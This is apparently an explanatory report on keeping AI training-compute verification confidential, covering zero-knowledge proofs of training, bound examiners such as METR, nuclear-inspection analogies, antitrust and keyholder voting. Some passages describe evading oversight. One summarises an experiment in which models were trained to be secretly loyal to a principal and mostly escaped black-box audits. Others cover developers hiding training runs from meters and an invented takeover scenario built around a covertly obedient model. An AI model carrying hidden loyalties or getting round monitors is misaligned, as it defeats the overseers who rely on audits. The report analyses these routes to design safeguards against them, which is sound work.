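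The counter also covers only the declared run. As with meter readings, someone has to check that the developer's other chips weren't training something else. Taps could reveal a second run on the same network, but not one in a building without taps.

### The estimates of cost and time

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their design would make training 2% to 10% more expensive, or $2 million to $10 million for a run that costs $100 million. Most of the increase would come from performing additions in a fixed order. In a test on eight H100 chips training a model with 7 billion parameters, this slowed each step by 1.6% for texts of 2,048 tokens and 8.2% for texts of 8,192. They estimate that hashing the intermediate values would add 0.5% to 1.5%, and that about 10,600 proofs, most of which check a single operation, would add about 0.33%.

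The measurements cover only one way of dividing a model among chips. Large runs often also split individual matrices between the chips in a server, and the available methods of fixing the order in that case reduced communication speed by 64% or 89%. The paper proposes purpose-built software to avoid this loss, but its effect on a whole run is untested.

The estimated cost of proving a complete training step, about $14,000, is probably far too low for a real run. The estimate is based on a step of 2,048 tokens. At that size, the 100,000 steps in the paper's example would cover about 200 million tokens, whereas the 6ND formula gives 15.6 trillion for Llama 3.1 405B. The adjustment to each weight is a sum over all the tokens in a step, so the cost of checking it grows with the size of the step. Proofs that check a single operation early in a layer would be less affected, and most of the proposed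 checks are of this kind.

The paper's other main estimate is that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, so it would be ready in mid-2029 if work had begun when the paper appeared. Its estimate for special verification chips is six to ten years. The shorter estimate depends on solving several of the paper's thirteen open problems at the same time. Three are critical: a faster way to fix the order of additions in the attention part of a model, a reliable way to match network traffic to the tables it carries, and a proof of *backpropagation*, the part of each training step that works out how to adjust the weights.

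Faulty chips could also make an honest developer fail a check. Large clusters produce roughly one undetected calculation error per 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours, so a run of 10 million GPU-hours would contain 100 to 1,000. If the auditor tolerates occasional errors, a developer could disguise deliberate changes as faults. A few hundred altered numbers wouldn't hide a doubling of compute, but the auditor still needs a rule for when a failed check counts as a violation.

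The design's core proofs rely on hashing, so the suspected weaknesses in elliptic curves that came to light in late 2026, after the paper was written, shouldn't affect them. Xia and colleagues place most current provers for large models in a family that commonly uses elliptic curves.

### Has anyone proved backpropagation?

In *zkDL*, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023) demonstrated a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation for an eight-layer network with over 10 million parameters. Their system took less than a second to prove each update on a batch of 64 images. In a later overview, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call backpropagation the riskiest of the open problems. Their statement that nobody has demonstrated such a proof for a million or more parameters is wrong if taken literally.

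zkDL solved a problem with a common function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. This is trivial for a chip but awkward to prove, because it isn't a combination of additions and multiplications. For each input Z, zkDL has the developer commit to two extra values: its size Z′, and a sign S that is 1 if Z is positive and 0 if it is negative. Three equations then describe the function in both directions:

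Z = Z′ × (2S − 1)

A = Z′ × S

G_Z = G_A × S

Here A is the output, G_A is the correction that arrives from the next layer during backpropagation, and G_Z is the correction passed to the previous layer. If Z is −3, then Z′ is 3 and S is 0, so A and G_Z are both zero. The equations have the same form across layers and steps, so the developer can stack them and prove them together in any order, which shortens the proof.

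In its more detailed statement, the 2026 paper claims only that nobody has proved backpropagation for a *full language model* in *native floating-point arithmetic*, which fits the earlier results. zkDL converts its numbers to whole numbers before the proof, and its network was not a language model. VeriLoRA proves backpropagation for language models with up to 13 billion parameters, but it also uses whole numbers, and only a small added part of the model changes. The open task is to prove the GPU's own rounded calculation for a language model in which every weight changes. The proposed first target is a model with a million parameters, and Llama 3.1 405B is about 400,000 times larger.

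### What rivals would still learn

In zkDL, the verifier knows the network's structure, the number of training steps and the learning rates. Baker and colleagues found that later systems for language models also did not hide the model's architecture. The 2026 design reveals less, because it keeps the specification private and publishes only its hash, but a rival could still infer the number of layers and the approximate scale of the run. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider this acceptable because regulators already receive such information, but that reasoning does not apply to competitors.

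The design hides much less about scale and schedule. The maximum number of FLOP, the running total, the planned number of steps and the training schedule are all public. If the example run had 100,000 steps of 10^21 FLOP each, the developer would publish a new link every 25 seconds, and the total would rise by 10^21 each time. A rival could use this to estimate the number of chips, work out the end date on the first day and notice every interruption within a minute. The keyholders would learn more about the schedule than they could from a daily total.

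Hiding the counter would be fairly simple. Each step proof could contain a commitment to the running total instead of the total itself. The next proof would privately open this commitment, add the FLOP for the new step, show that the new total was below the limit, and commit to that total. The virtual machine can already check private numbers, so this would need only a few extra hashes. If all developers used the regime's threshold as their limit, the limit wouldn't reveal anyone's plans either.

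The rival would no longer learn the number of FLOP in a step, but it could still count the links and see when they appeared. To hide the schedule as well, the developer could publish one root a day covering all of that day's steps, and keep publishing meaningless roots on days when it wasn't training. The auditor would then have to request "a step 37% of the way through the run" instead of step 37,000, and the comparison between the taps and the chain would have to take place inside a proof. The taps' own output would have to be hidden in the same way.

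With these changes, the keyholders would learn only a yes or no, but problems could go unnoticed for longer. With one root a day, a developer could run for almost a day beyond its limit before the next proof was due.

### Training methods outside the design

The 2026 design covers the main training of *dense* models, which use all their parameters for every token. The paper starts there because dense models are the simplest to verify and later stages of training build on the main one. But much frontier training now falls outside this scope.

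**Sparse models.** In a mixture-of-experts model, each token's path through the network depends on the data, so the developer can't specify every operation beforehand. It would have to commit to each path during training and prove that the path was computed correctly. The FLOP count might still be predictable if every token used the same number of experts, but the proof would also have to show that no extra experts ran.

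In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training material, so the developer can't commit to the dataset in advance. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest committing to the random seeds and proving that the model's attempts follow from them. They recommend starting with tasks that have fixed scoring rules, such as mathematics and programming, because then there is no separate scoring model to verify. To measure compute, the proof would also have to cover attempts the developer discarded.

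The design assumes that the auditor can monitor every link between servers. When a run spans several data centres, different companies or governments may control parts of the network, and the parties would have to combine records that arrive at different times.

According to the paper, all of these could be added without a redesign. Until someone adds them, a developer could avoid the proof by choosing a training method it doesn't cover, unless the keyholders refused to approve such runs.

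### Proving the result instead

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), published in October, needs less computation because it proves only how well the finished model performs, not the training steps. The developer first commits to the model's weights. The auditor then chooses some test texts, and the developer proves the score that the committed model gets on them. The developer can't train the model on these texts because it commits to the weights before seeing them.

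The time needed to produce a proof doesn't depend on how long the model was trained. Liang and colleagues measured proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. These times are for texts of 512 tokens and cover the main operations, not a complete proof. Checking took less than half a second.

A proof of a model's score can't show that its training run stayed below a threshold, because it doesn't depend on the number of training steps. A poor score doesn't indicate a small run, since the developer could commit to a copy saved early in training, or deliberately damage the model, and then truthfully prove its low score. The keyholders could prevent this substitution by requiring the developer to prove that it was serving the committed model to customers. But a company might keep its strongest model for internal use, and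 a large run can also produce a poor model.

A high score is somewhat more informative, since a capable model must have taken a fair amount of compute to produce. But that amount falls as methods improve. If better algorithms halve the compute needed every eight months, a score that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take about 1.25 × 10^25 in two years. A developer can also reach a high score with much less compute of its own by training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A score could give the keyholders a reason to investigate, but they couldn't reliably convert it into a number of FLOP.

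zkLLMPoT is better suited to the decision that follows a threshold check. Keyholders who are considering a large run, or the release of the resulting model, may want to know whether it passed an agreed safety test. Liang and colleagues give the example of measuring how a model responds to a set of texts about refusals or toxic language, with an acceptable range of scores fixed in advance. The developer would not have to reveal its weights or training data. It would have to reveal the model's architecture, though, which the June design keeps secret, and the proof applies to a copy of the model converted to whole numbers, which may behave slightly differently from the original.

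## Human examiners bound to secrecy

Zero-knowledge proofs of frontier training are years away, but people can inspect a usage record now. An *examiner* is a person or body that sees the usage record and reports only agreed findings to the keyholders. Company audits work similarly, in that an auditor reads the books and reports an opinion to the shareholders.

Examiners can also settle questions that are hard to write into a program. Suppose the example developer declares three runs of 4 × 10^25 FLOP each, all under the threshold of 10^26. An examiner looks through the files and finds that the second run started from the finished weights of the first, and the third from those of the second. The three are therefore one run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which needed approval.

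### Examiners, keyholders and regulators

| Role | Sees the usage record | Keeps a copy | Decides whether a run may proceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner | Yes | No | No |
| Keyholder | No | No | Yes, by vote |
| Regulator that collects data | Yes | Yes | Depends on the law |

A regulator with its own copy of the record can use it later for another purpose or lose it to hackers. An examiner can avoid both problems by working at the developer's site and leaving all notes there.

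The parties could limit the examiner to three answers: no run passed the threshold without approval, a run did, or the examiner could not tell. With fixed wording, a dishonest examiner has little room to hide information in the report. Without the third answer, a developer could withhold files and be cleared for lack of evidence.

### What European law requires and promises

The EU's AI Act relies on a regulator that collects data. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the 10^25 FLOP compute threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers will often learn this before the model meets the threshold because they allocate compute in advance, according to Recital 112 of the Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. If the example developer had firmly planned a run of 10^26 FLOP, its two weeks could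 run out before training began.

The notice must include "the information necessary to demonstrate" that the model meets the condition (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*). Read literally, this doesn't require an exact total, since evidence of at least 10^25 FLOP would be enough. A developer may argue in the same notice that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, but must substantiate the argument. If a developer fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can classify the model on its own initiative.

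The Commission can learn much more on request. Annex XI of the Act requires developers to document the computing and time used for training, two of the things a rival would most like to know.

Article 78 requires everyone involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of such information, including trade secrets and source code. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary for their task. They must protect it against cyberattack and delete it once they no longer need it.

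The article also has exceptions for whistleblowers who reveal misconduct under EU trade secrets law and for information exchanged between authorities. The Commission and member states may also share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if an agreement with them guarantees adequate confidentiality. Under European law, a developer's data could therefore already reach a foreign government.

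### When the recipient is a foreign state

A duty of secrecy deters leaks through the threat of punishment. This can work against an official who might lose a job or go to prison, or against a company that the developer could sue, but it works much less well against a state.

Suppose the foreign government in the example regime received the full usage record and passed it to a domestic AI company. The developer might never find out, because its competitor could have many other reasons to buy more chips or bring a launch forward. If the developer did find out, it would struggle to find a court that could help, since states are generally immune from lawsuits in each other's courts. The other keyholders could expel the government from the regime, but the government would still have the information.

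A state can also override a citizen's promise of secrecy. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, for example, requires organisations and citizens to cooperate with intelligence work. An inspecting body may not know that a government is using it. Gellman reported in the Washington Post (*U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N.*, 1999) that American intelligence services had placed agents and eavesdropping equipment in UN arms inspection teams for three years without the UN agency's knowledge.

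A legal duty of secrecy still gives an honest official grounds to refuse a colleague's request, and it makes it awkward for a government to use the information openly. But a developer should assume that a foreign government's intelligence service can read anything in that government's files, so it is safer to send the government only the examiner's finding. The foreign government might distrust an examiner from the developer's country, so the two sides could choose one from a third country, with each having the right to reject candidates.

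### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The nearest working example is voluntary and has no keyholders. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". Instead, it lets outside evaluators see such material and publish their conclusions. One of these evaluators is METR, an American nonprofit that tests frontier AI models.

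On 5 November METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what Anthropic provided, which included measurements from the main training and from reinforcement learning, the training compute in each area, benchmark scores for internal models, forecasts for a future model and interviews with staff. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) puts the work at the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for just over eleven weeks. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself.

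Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty, and were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. An examiner could use a finding like this last one to answer keyholders' questions about a developer's compute without revealing how much the developer used.

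The public could see little of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. According to Bot Mutiny, the withheld material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

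Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between making models more capable and making them safer. Bot Mutiny reports that this happened midway through the assessment, before METR had reached a conclusion on it. Keyholders who relied on an examiner would need a right of access that the developer couldn't withdraw.

### What a reader can check after redaction

METR was free to describe the benchmark analysis, so readers can examine it. The main estimate was that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and other reasonable assumptions gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Readers can dispute those assumptions, but they can't tell how far the hidden evidence supports METR's overall judgement.

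METR's agreement with Anthropic let METR disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. An examiner in a keyholder regime would need the same right, because readers otherwise couldn't tell a finding based on hidden evidence from one based on no evidence.

Readers can also judge whether an examiner will contradict the company that gave it access. In May, METR (2026) wrote of an earlier Anthropic risk report, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI-driven progress.

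That disagreement involved a figure close to a limit. Anthropic's public report in August described a substantial speed-up from AI, but one below a factor of two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, as Brinsa recounts. The public wording would have fitted 1.2 equally well, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Keyholders who receive only a yes or no similarly can't tell a run at 98.5% of the threshold from one far below it.

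In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), a METR employee who had not seen the unredacted assessment concluded from the public version that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) objects to evaluators who publish only a verdict, because outsiders can't tell whether the evaluators investigated competently and companies can get away with hiring friendly ones. Cotra also thinks most current claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify.

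The objection is weaker for a compute threshold. Once the parties agree on what to count, two competent examiners with the same record should reach the same answer about whether a run passed 10^26 FLOP. Keyholders who doubted the first examiner could send a second without making any evidence public. But examiners need judgement to decide whether a developer's safeguards are good enough for a large run, and the keyholders can't evaluate that judgement without seeing some of the evidence.

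### Auditors with many clients

On 3 December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September.

Examiners' depth of access may vary. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November and said they met its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but argued that they fell short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's earlier promise to give evaluators the same access as employees.

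An auditor with several clients learns the secrets of competing companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot in which METR assessed risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

METR (2026) keeps such work separate by sorting information into six levels of confidentiality and giving each unreleased model an animal codename. Only researchers evaluating a model can see its outputs. METR also warns staff against forecasting on public prediction markets about topics they may have inside knowledge of, and against confirming that METR does not have access to something, since that helps outsiders work out what it does have.

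In March, attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models, and in May they tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes that they obtained no sensitive information in either incident. A body that stored usage records from every frontier developer would be a more valuable target, which is another reason to leave the records at the developers' own sites.

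Examiners also take their knowledge with them when they change jobs. Bot Mutiny notes that one member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Keyholders would worry that examiners might favour a future employer, and the developer would worry that they might leave to join a rival. Banning examiners from working for any frontier developer for a year or two afterwards would address both concerns, but would make them harder to recruit.

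### Managed access in nuclear inspections

Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar conflict for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries are not secretly making nuclear weapons, and its inspectors visit plants whose designs are commercially valuable or could help someone build a bomb. The IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s) between State(s) and the International Atomic Energy Agency for the Application of Safeguards* (1997) provides for *managed access* to address this conflict.

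Under Article 7, a country can ask for arrangements that protect such information during a visit. For example, the inspectors might follow an agreed route, or the plant's staff might cover a piece of equipment. But the arrangements must not prevent the agency from obtaining "credible assurance of the absence of undeclared nuclear materials and activities". If the country covers so much that the inspectors can't get that assurance, it has not met its obligation.

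Two other articles would suit a compute regime. Article 11 gives a country three months to reject a proposed inspector, and a developer could have a similar right to refuse an examiner who had recently worked for a rival. Article 15 requires the agency to maintain a strict system for protecting secrets, including conditions of employment for its staff and procedures for dealing with breaches.

### Matching warheads without seeing the design

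Arms-control researchers have also looked for ways to check a warhead without learning how it works. A treaty might require a country to dismantle some of its warheads, and inspectors would need to know that the objects presented were genuine. CIVET, mentioned earlier, measured a warhead's radiation and relied on a computer to hide the details. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposed a method in which the final measurement contains no secret information.

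The inspectors compare each object with a *template*, a warhead they have good reason to think is genuine, perhaps because they picked it at random from a deployed missile. They send neutrons through the object and count how many arrive at each of many detectors on the other side. Denser parts let fewer neutrons through, so the counts alone would form a picture of the design. To prevent this, the country that owns the warhead secretly loads each detector with a starting count, chosen so that a genuine warhead brings every detector to the same total.

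With invented numbers and two detectors, the results would look like this:

| Detector | Secret starting count | Added by a genuine warhead | Total | Added by a fake | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 | 300 | 1,000 | 450 | 1,150 |
| 2 | 200 | 800 | 1,000 | 800 | 1,000 |

The inspectors read only the totals. Apart from random variation, a genuine warhead of any design gives 1,000 at both detectors. The total at detector 1 reveals the fake.

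The owner could try to cheat by choosing starting counts that suit the fake. The inspectors therefore ask for two sets of loaded detectors and toss a coin to decide which set to use on the template and which on the object. If the owner has prepared one set for each, the inspectors will use them the wrong way round half the time, which exposes the fraud. After ten rounds, the chance of escaping detection is 1 in 1,024.

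The 2014 paper tested the idea with calculations. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) then demonstrated it with real neutrons on arrangements of metal cubes.

### Where the comparison with compute breaks down

The warhead method needs a template, and no template exists for a new training run. The keyholders want to know how large the run is and whether it is safe enough to proceed, and they can't learn either by matching. Matching would be useful for narrower purposes, such as confirming that the model a developer serves to customers is the approved one. This could be done by comparing hashes, which is much easier than the neutron measurements used on warheads, although even a harmless update to the model would change its hash.

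Software is also easy to copy. A developer that deletes a model's weights in front of an examiner may have another copy elsewhere, whereas a warhead is gone once inspectors have watched a country dismantle it.

Nuclear inspectors can also look for physical evidence of past work. They wipe surfaces with cloths, and laboratories can identify tiny particles of enriched uranium in the samples long after the work took place. A chip that has finished a training run looks much like one that has run models for customers, so a compute examiner depends on records made at the time.

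Managed access works best when inspectors can check what they need to without seeing confidential information. For example, they may be able to confirm how far a plant enriches uranium without seeing inside a centrifuge. In a data centre, however, the examiner has to check the number of chips and the hours they ran, which is also what a rival wants to know. The developer can keep its training code off the screens during a visit, but it has to rely on the examiner to keep the scale and schedule of its training secret.

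### When the keyholders are competitors

An examiner can also help with a problem in competition law. Every request for approval tells two rival developers what another company intends, and competition authorities worry about rivals learning each other's plans. Requiring a minimum number of contributors can protect industry statistics, but not approval requests, because each request concerns one named company. Cotra notes that companies already find it very hard, socially and legally, to share detailed information with competitors in private.

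The rival keyholders could receive only the examiner's finding, and could appoint an outside trustee to vote for them. Companies planning a merger similarly use a *clean team*, a small group that reviews sensitive data and keeps it from the people who set prices and plan products.

Using an examiner does not reduce a second legal risk, which comes from the vote itself. If two developers vote to stop a third from training a larger model, competitors have jointly limited what another company can offer its customers. An agreement to hold back new models could be illegal even if the companies never exchanged confidential data.

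Four subscribers to AI services have already made this kind of argument in court. On 18 September, they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which reduced the value of paid subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Their evidence is mostly public statements. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down, and leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed the same day.

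These are allegations, and a few public replies are much less than a formal voting system. But if plaintiffs can base a case on public statements, a signed agreement that lets rivals veto each other's training runs would give them far more evidence.

The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, and they do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Amodei's essay had acknowledged the antitrust problem and suggested that the US government mediate talks between the companies "or at least enable" them.

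In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered opposed a formal exemption from competition law, though they welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance might be enough to cover an examiner who passes a single finding to rival companies. A binding veto would probably need a statute that created the keyholders and set out the grounds on which they could refuse. Without such a statute, the safest choice in the example regime would be to replace the two rival developers with independent bodies, although the rivals would then lose the direct check on each other that was the reason for including them.

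## Whether keyholders can restrain what they cannot see

The keyholders may have to vote on a run knowing only that it is above the threshold, whether the evidence comes from a sealed machine, a proof or an examiner. Critics of confidentiality can argue that such a vote is worthless, and critics of disclosure that better-informed keyholders would be dangerous. The two sides fear that different parties will gain too much power.

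### Why confidential approval might become automatic

The argument against confidentiality has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Keyholders exist to stop any one actor from using frontier compute alone.
2. They can refuse a run only on grounds they can see.
3. Confidential reports hide those grounds.
4. Keyholders will therefore approve every run, and approval becomes automatic.

If every request contains only the words "over the threshold", an honest request looks the same as a dishonest one, so the keyholders must approve both or refuse both. Refusing everything would end frontier training, so they would probably approve everything. This could be worse than having no vote, because a developer with a dangerous project could say that independent parties had approved it.

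The first premise is mostly right, but a veto can do more than stop a particular run. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) discuss giving blocs of states a veto over each other's AI computing. They expect that states would rarely use it. Its main value would be as leverage, because a state falling behind could press the leader to slow down or share its technology. This restraint works even if the state knows nothing about the run it threatens to block, which also makes it easy to abuse.

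Keyholders can refuse to authorize a training run because a developer has shown them too little, even if they have seen no evidence of a problem. A bank can likewise turn down a borrower who has no financial records without evidence that the borrower is insolvent. Baker and colleagues point out that nuclear non-proliferation inspectors may already presume that a country which refuses to cooperate is hiding a violation. But the parties have to agree beforehand on what a developer must show. Otherwise hostile keyholders could always ask for more, and friendly ones could approve a run without asking for anything.

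Whether confidential reports hide the grounds for refusal depends on what they leave out.

| Information | Does a keyholder need it to judge a run? | Value to a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Methods, such as model structure and training recipe | Rarely | High |
| Purpose of the model | Yes | Moderate, because it reveals product plans |
| Users, including who controls access to the model | Yes | Low for a public product, high for a military one |
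| Safeguards, such as safety tests and security | Yes | Low for test results, higher for security details |

A usage record contains hardly anything about the last three rows, so a keyholder would have nearly the same grounds for refusing a training run whether the record was secret or public. As Aarne and Petrie note, malicious use often depends on what people do with the result of a computation rather than on the computation itself.

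Keyholders have to ask about purpose directly. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) suggests requiring developers to report what each model is for, mainly to make it harder to disguise one large system as several small ones. A developer can lie, but keyholders can compare its report with how it later uses the model and punish it if the two don't match.

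However, methods and purpose are not always separate. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained models to be secretly loyal to a particular principal, the party whose interests the model serves. Auditors questioned the models without looking inside them. They did better once they knew who the principal was, but still missed most of the loyalties. Checking the training data reliably found the examples that had planted the loyalty. The best evidence of a model's purpose may therefore be in its training data, which developers guard as part of their methods.

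So the argument works against a regime in which keyholders learn only the size of a run. It is much weaker if developers must also disclose the run's purpose, users and safeguards, and an examiner can read the training data.

### Why disclosure might concentrate power

The opposing argument also starts from the fear that one party will gain too much control. Full reports would give keyholders commercial and military intelligence, which a rival among them could use to time a veto for the most damage. Whoever held the reports from every developer would know more about the industry than anyone in it and could use that knowledge for purposes outside the regime, creating the kind of concentration of power the regime was meant to prevent.

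Baker and colleagues support verification but warn that, without restraint, it could "compromise sensitive information, hinder innovation, and centralize information and power". They recommend confidential methods and would apply the rules only to large-scale computing, which they define as thousands of advanced chips running for several months. If a monitoring device can also switch chips off, they suggest requiring several parties to approve its use.

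O'Gara and colleagues add that governments could use poorly designed hardware controls to increase surveillance of citizens and suppress legitimate activities. In an appendix on privacy and misuse, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues accept that governments could in principle use flexHEG for more efficient mass surveillance. They reply that a determined government could get a similar result by allowing powerful chips to be sold only to licensed cloud companies and ordering those companies to watch their customers. They would put the hardware only in data-centre chips, never in personal devices. Under their proposal, no data would leave a chip without its owner's knowledge and permission, and laws or even constitutions would limit the rules that governments could impose.

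The reply about cloud companies shows that flexHEG would not give governments an entirely new power. But a government that hesitates to build a surveillance system from scratch may still be tempted to use one that others built for a good reason. The promise that owners can review outgoing data also protects them less if they would lose their licences for refusing to send it.

The claim about military and commercial intelligence is strong for a full log but weaker for a list of completed safety tests. Limiting disclosure also doesn't remove the power of the vote, since a keyholder can threaten to refuse without seeing any data.

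Baker and colleagues describe a scheme that would let outsiders know about every licence but not block any. A small, known group of the developer's own chips would issue the licences, and the outsiders would monitor all communication with those chips. This would protect an honest developer from a hostile veto, but keyholders could only raise an alarm about a dangerous run, and somebody else would have to stop it.

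The argument also leaves out the power of the developer, who benefits from secrecy. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that companies could accumulate power unnoticed by using advanced models internally before anyone outside has access to them. It recommends "targeted transparency", in which an oversight board ensures that selected parties receive adequate information. This falls between telling all the keyholders everything and telling them nothing.

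Three invented cases show how the two arguments fare in practice.

### A run meant to serve a takeover

In the first case, a few executives at the example developer want a model that secretly obeys them so they can use it to seize control of the government. Training it will take 3 × 10^26 FLOP, three times the threshold.

A company could hide a large training run by leaving some of its meters out of the proof. Showing the keyholders the full usage record wouldn't expose the run, because that record would omit the same chips. To find it, inspectors would need a complete register of chips or a report from someone inside the company.

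Baker and colleagues think the number of people involved makes a leak plausible. The published credits for GPT-4 list 287 contributors, and those for Google's Gemini list 1,254. Baker and colleagues propose that developers regularly send relevant employees to an office that the inspecting side has secured. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so the employer couldn't tell who had reported something. But a small, loyal group might keep the secret, and they expect AI to reduce the number of people a project needs.

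The executives could instead request approval and describe the model as an ordinary product. Its usage record would look like that of any other large run, so here too disclosing the full record would achieve little. The useful evidence would be the training data, the list of people who control the finished model and the rules for changing that list. If these were also confidential, the keyholders would approve the run unable to recognise the danger, as critics of confidentiality fear.

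An examiner should therefore see all three. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) similarly argues that many key details should stay confidential and need expert judgement to interpret. The keyholders could also make their approval conditional on safeguards that don't depend on detecting bad intentions. For example, they could require the developer to get agreement from people outside the executives' circle before anyone changes the model or removes its restrictions.

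### A veto timed to delay a competitor

In the second case, the foreign government wants to protect a company in its own country that will release a model in two months. It persuades both rival developers to vote with it against the example developer's run, and all three cite "unresolved safety concerns".

Under the three-of-five rule, their three refusals are enough to block the run. A delay would be expensive. If the developer's chips cost $3 billion and lose their value evenly over four years, they lose about $2 million a day. The chips could do other work in the meantime, but the developer might lose customers to a competitor that released a model first.

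Full records would make this tactic more effective. If chips needed new licences every six days, the three could wait until the run was almost complete and then refuse to renew. With less information they would have to guess the best moment, though the request for approval would still give them a rough idea.

Confidentiality alone can't prevent this abuse, because the three have enough votes whatever they know. Better voting rules would help more. A single approval could cover a run up to its full stated size, and the keyholders could withdraw it only for specified reasons, such as a failed safety test. Keyholders who refused a run would have to name the requirement it hadn't met, and an independent panel could overrule them if the run had met every requirement.

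The keyholders also need a deadline, or they could delay a run by never replying. Treating silence as approval would be risky, since a keyholder who was ill or under attack would then approve runs automatically. A deputy could vote instead, using a spare key that becomes valid when the deadline passes.

### An honest developer under suspicion

In the third case, the example developer has followed every rule, but a faulty meter produces an invalid reading, so the developer's monthly proof fails. The keyholders suspect the developer of hiding a training run. To clear itself, the developer may have to show them the compute usage data that the system was designed to keep confidential.

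Even an accurate check could cause this problem often. Suppose one report in 1,000 is dishonest, and the check catches every dishonest report but also fails 1% of honest ones. Out of 1,000 reports, it would flag one dishonest report and about ten honest ones, so about ten in eleven alarms would be false. If ten developers reported monthly, there would be about 1.2 false alarms a year, or one per developer about every eight years.

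The error rate could be higher at first. Ansari found that the mechanisms a treaty would need most, including on-chip metering and cryptographic proof of training, are also the least mature. One of Petrie and Aarne's design goals for flexHEG is that false alarms should be rare, so that they don't disrupt developers' work. False alarms would also weaken confidentiality if each one ended with a rival reading the usage record.

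Under full disclosure, this developer would be in less trouble, because the keyholders could look at the record and find the faulty meter. But that would require every honest developer to give up its secrets in advance. A confidential regime protects those secrets only if it can resolve most suspicions without showing the keyholders the whole record.

### Opening a sealed record

*Conditional opening* is a compromise in which the meter encrypts the record as it writes it, and each keyholder has a share of the decryption key. Several keyholders must combine their shares to open the record, and the agreement lets them do so only for a stated cause or after a fixed delay.

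The usual way to divide a key is Shamir's secret sharing, which encodes the key in a curve and makes each share a point on it. Two points determine a straight line and three determine a parabola, so a parabola suits a rule that requires three shares. A small example can illustrate this, using arithmetic that keeps only the remainder after division by 13.

Let the key be 6, and let 3 and 1 be two random numbers that nobody else knows. The share for keyholder number x is then

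6 + 3x + x².

The five keyholders receive 10, 3, 11, 8 and 7. If the first three cooperate, they can recover the key by taking three times the first share, subtracting three times the second and adding the third:

3 × 10 − 3 × 3 + 11 = 32, which leaves a remainder of 6.

With only the first two shares, two keyholders could get as far as 30 − 9 = 21, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 13. The third share could be any number from 0 to 12, and each would give a different key, so the two learn nothing about the key. Real keys are far longer, but the method is the same.

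Once the keyholders have assembled a key, they can open every record it protects. Each month's record should therefore have its own key, and chip identities should have a different key from power readings. With some methods, each keyholder can apply its share directly to the encrypted record, so nobody ever has the complete key.

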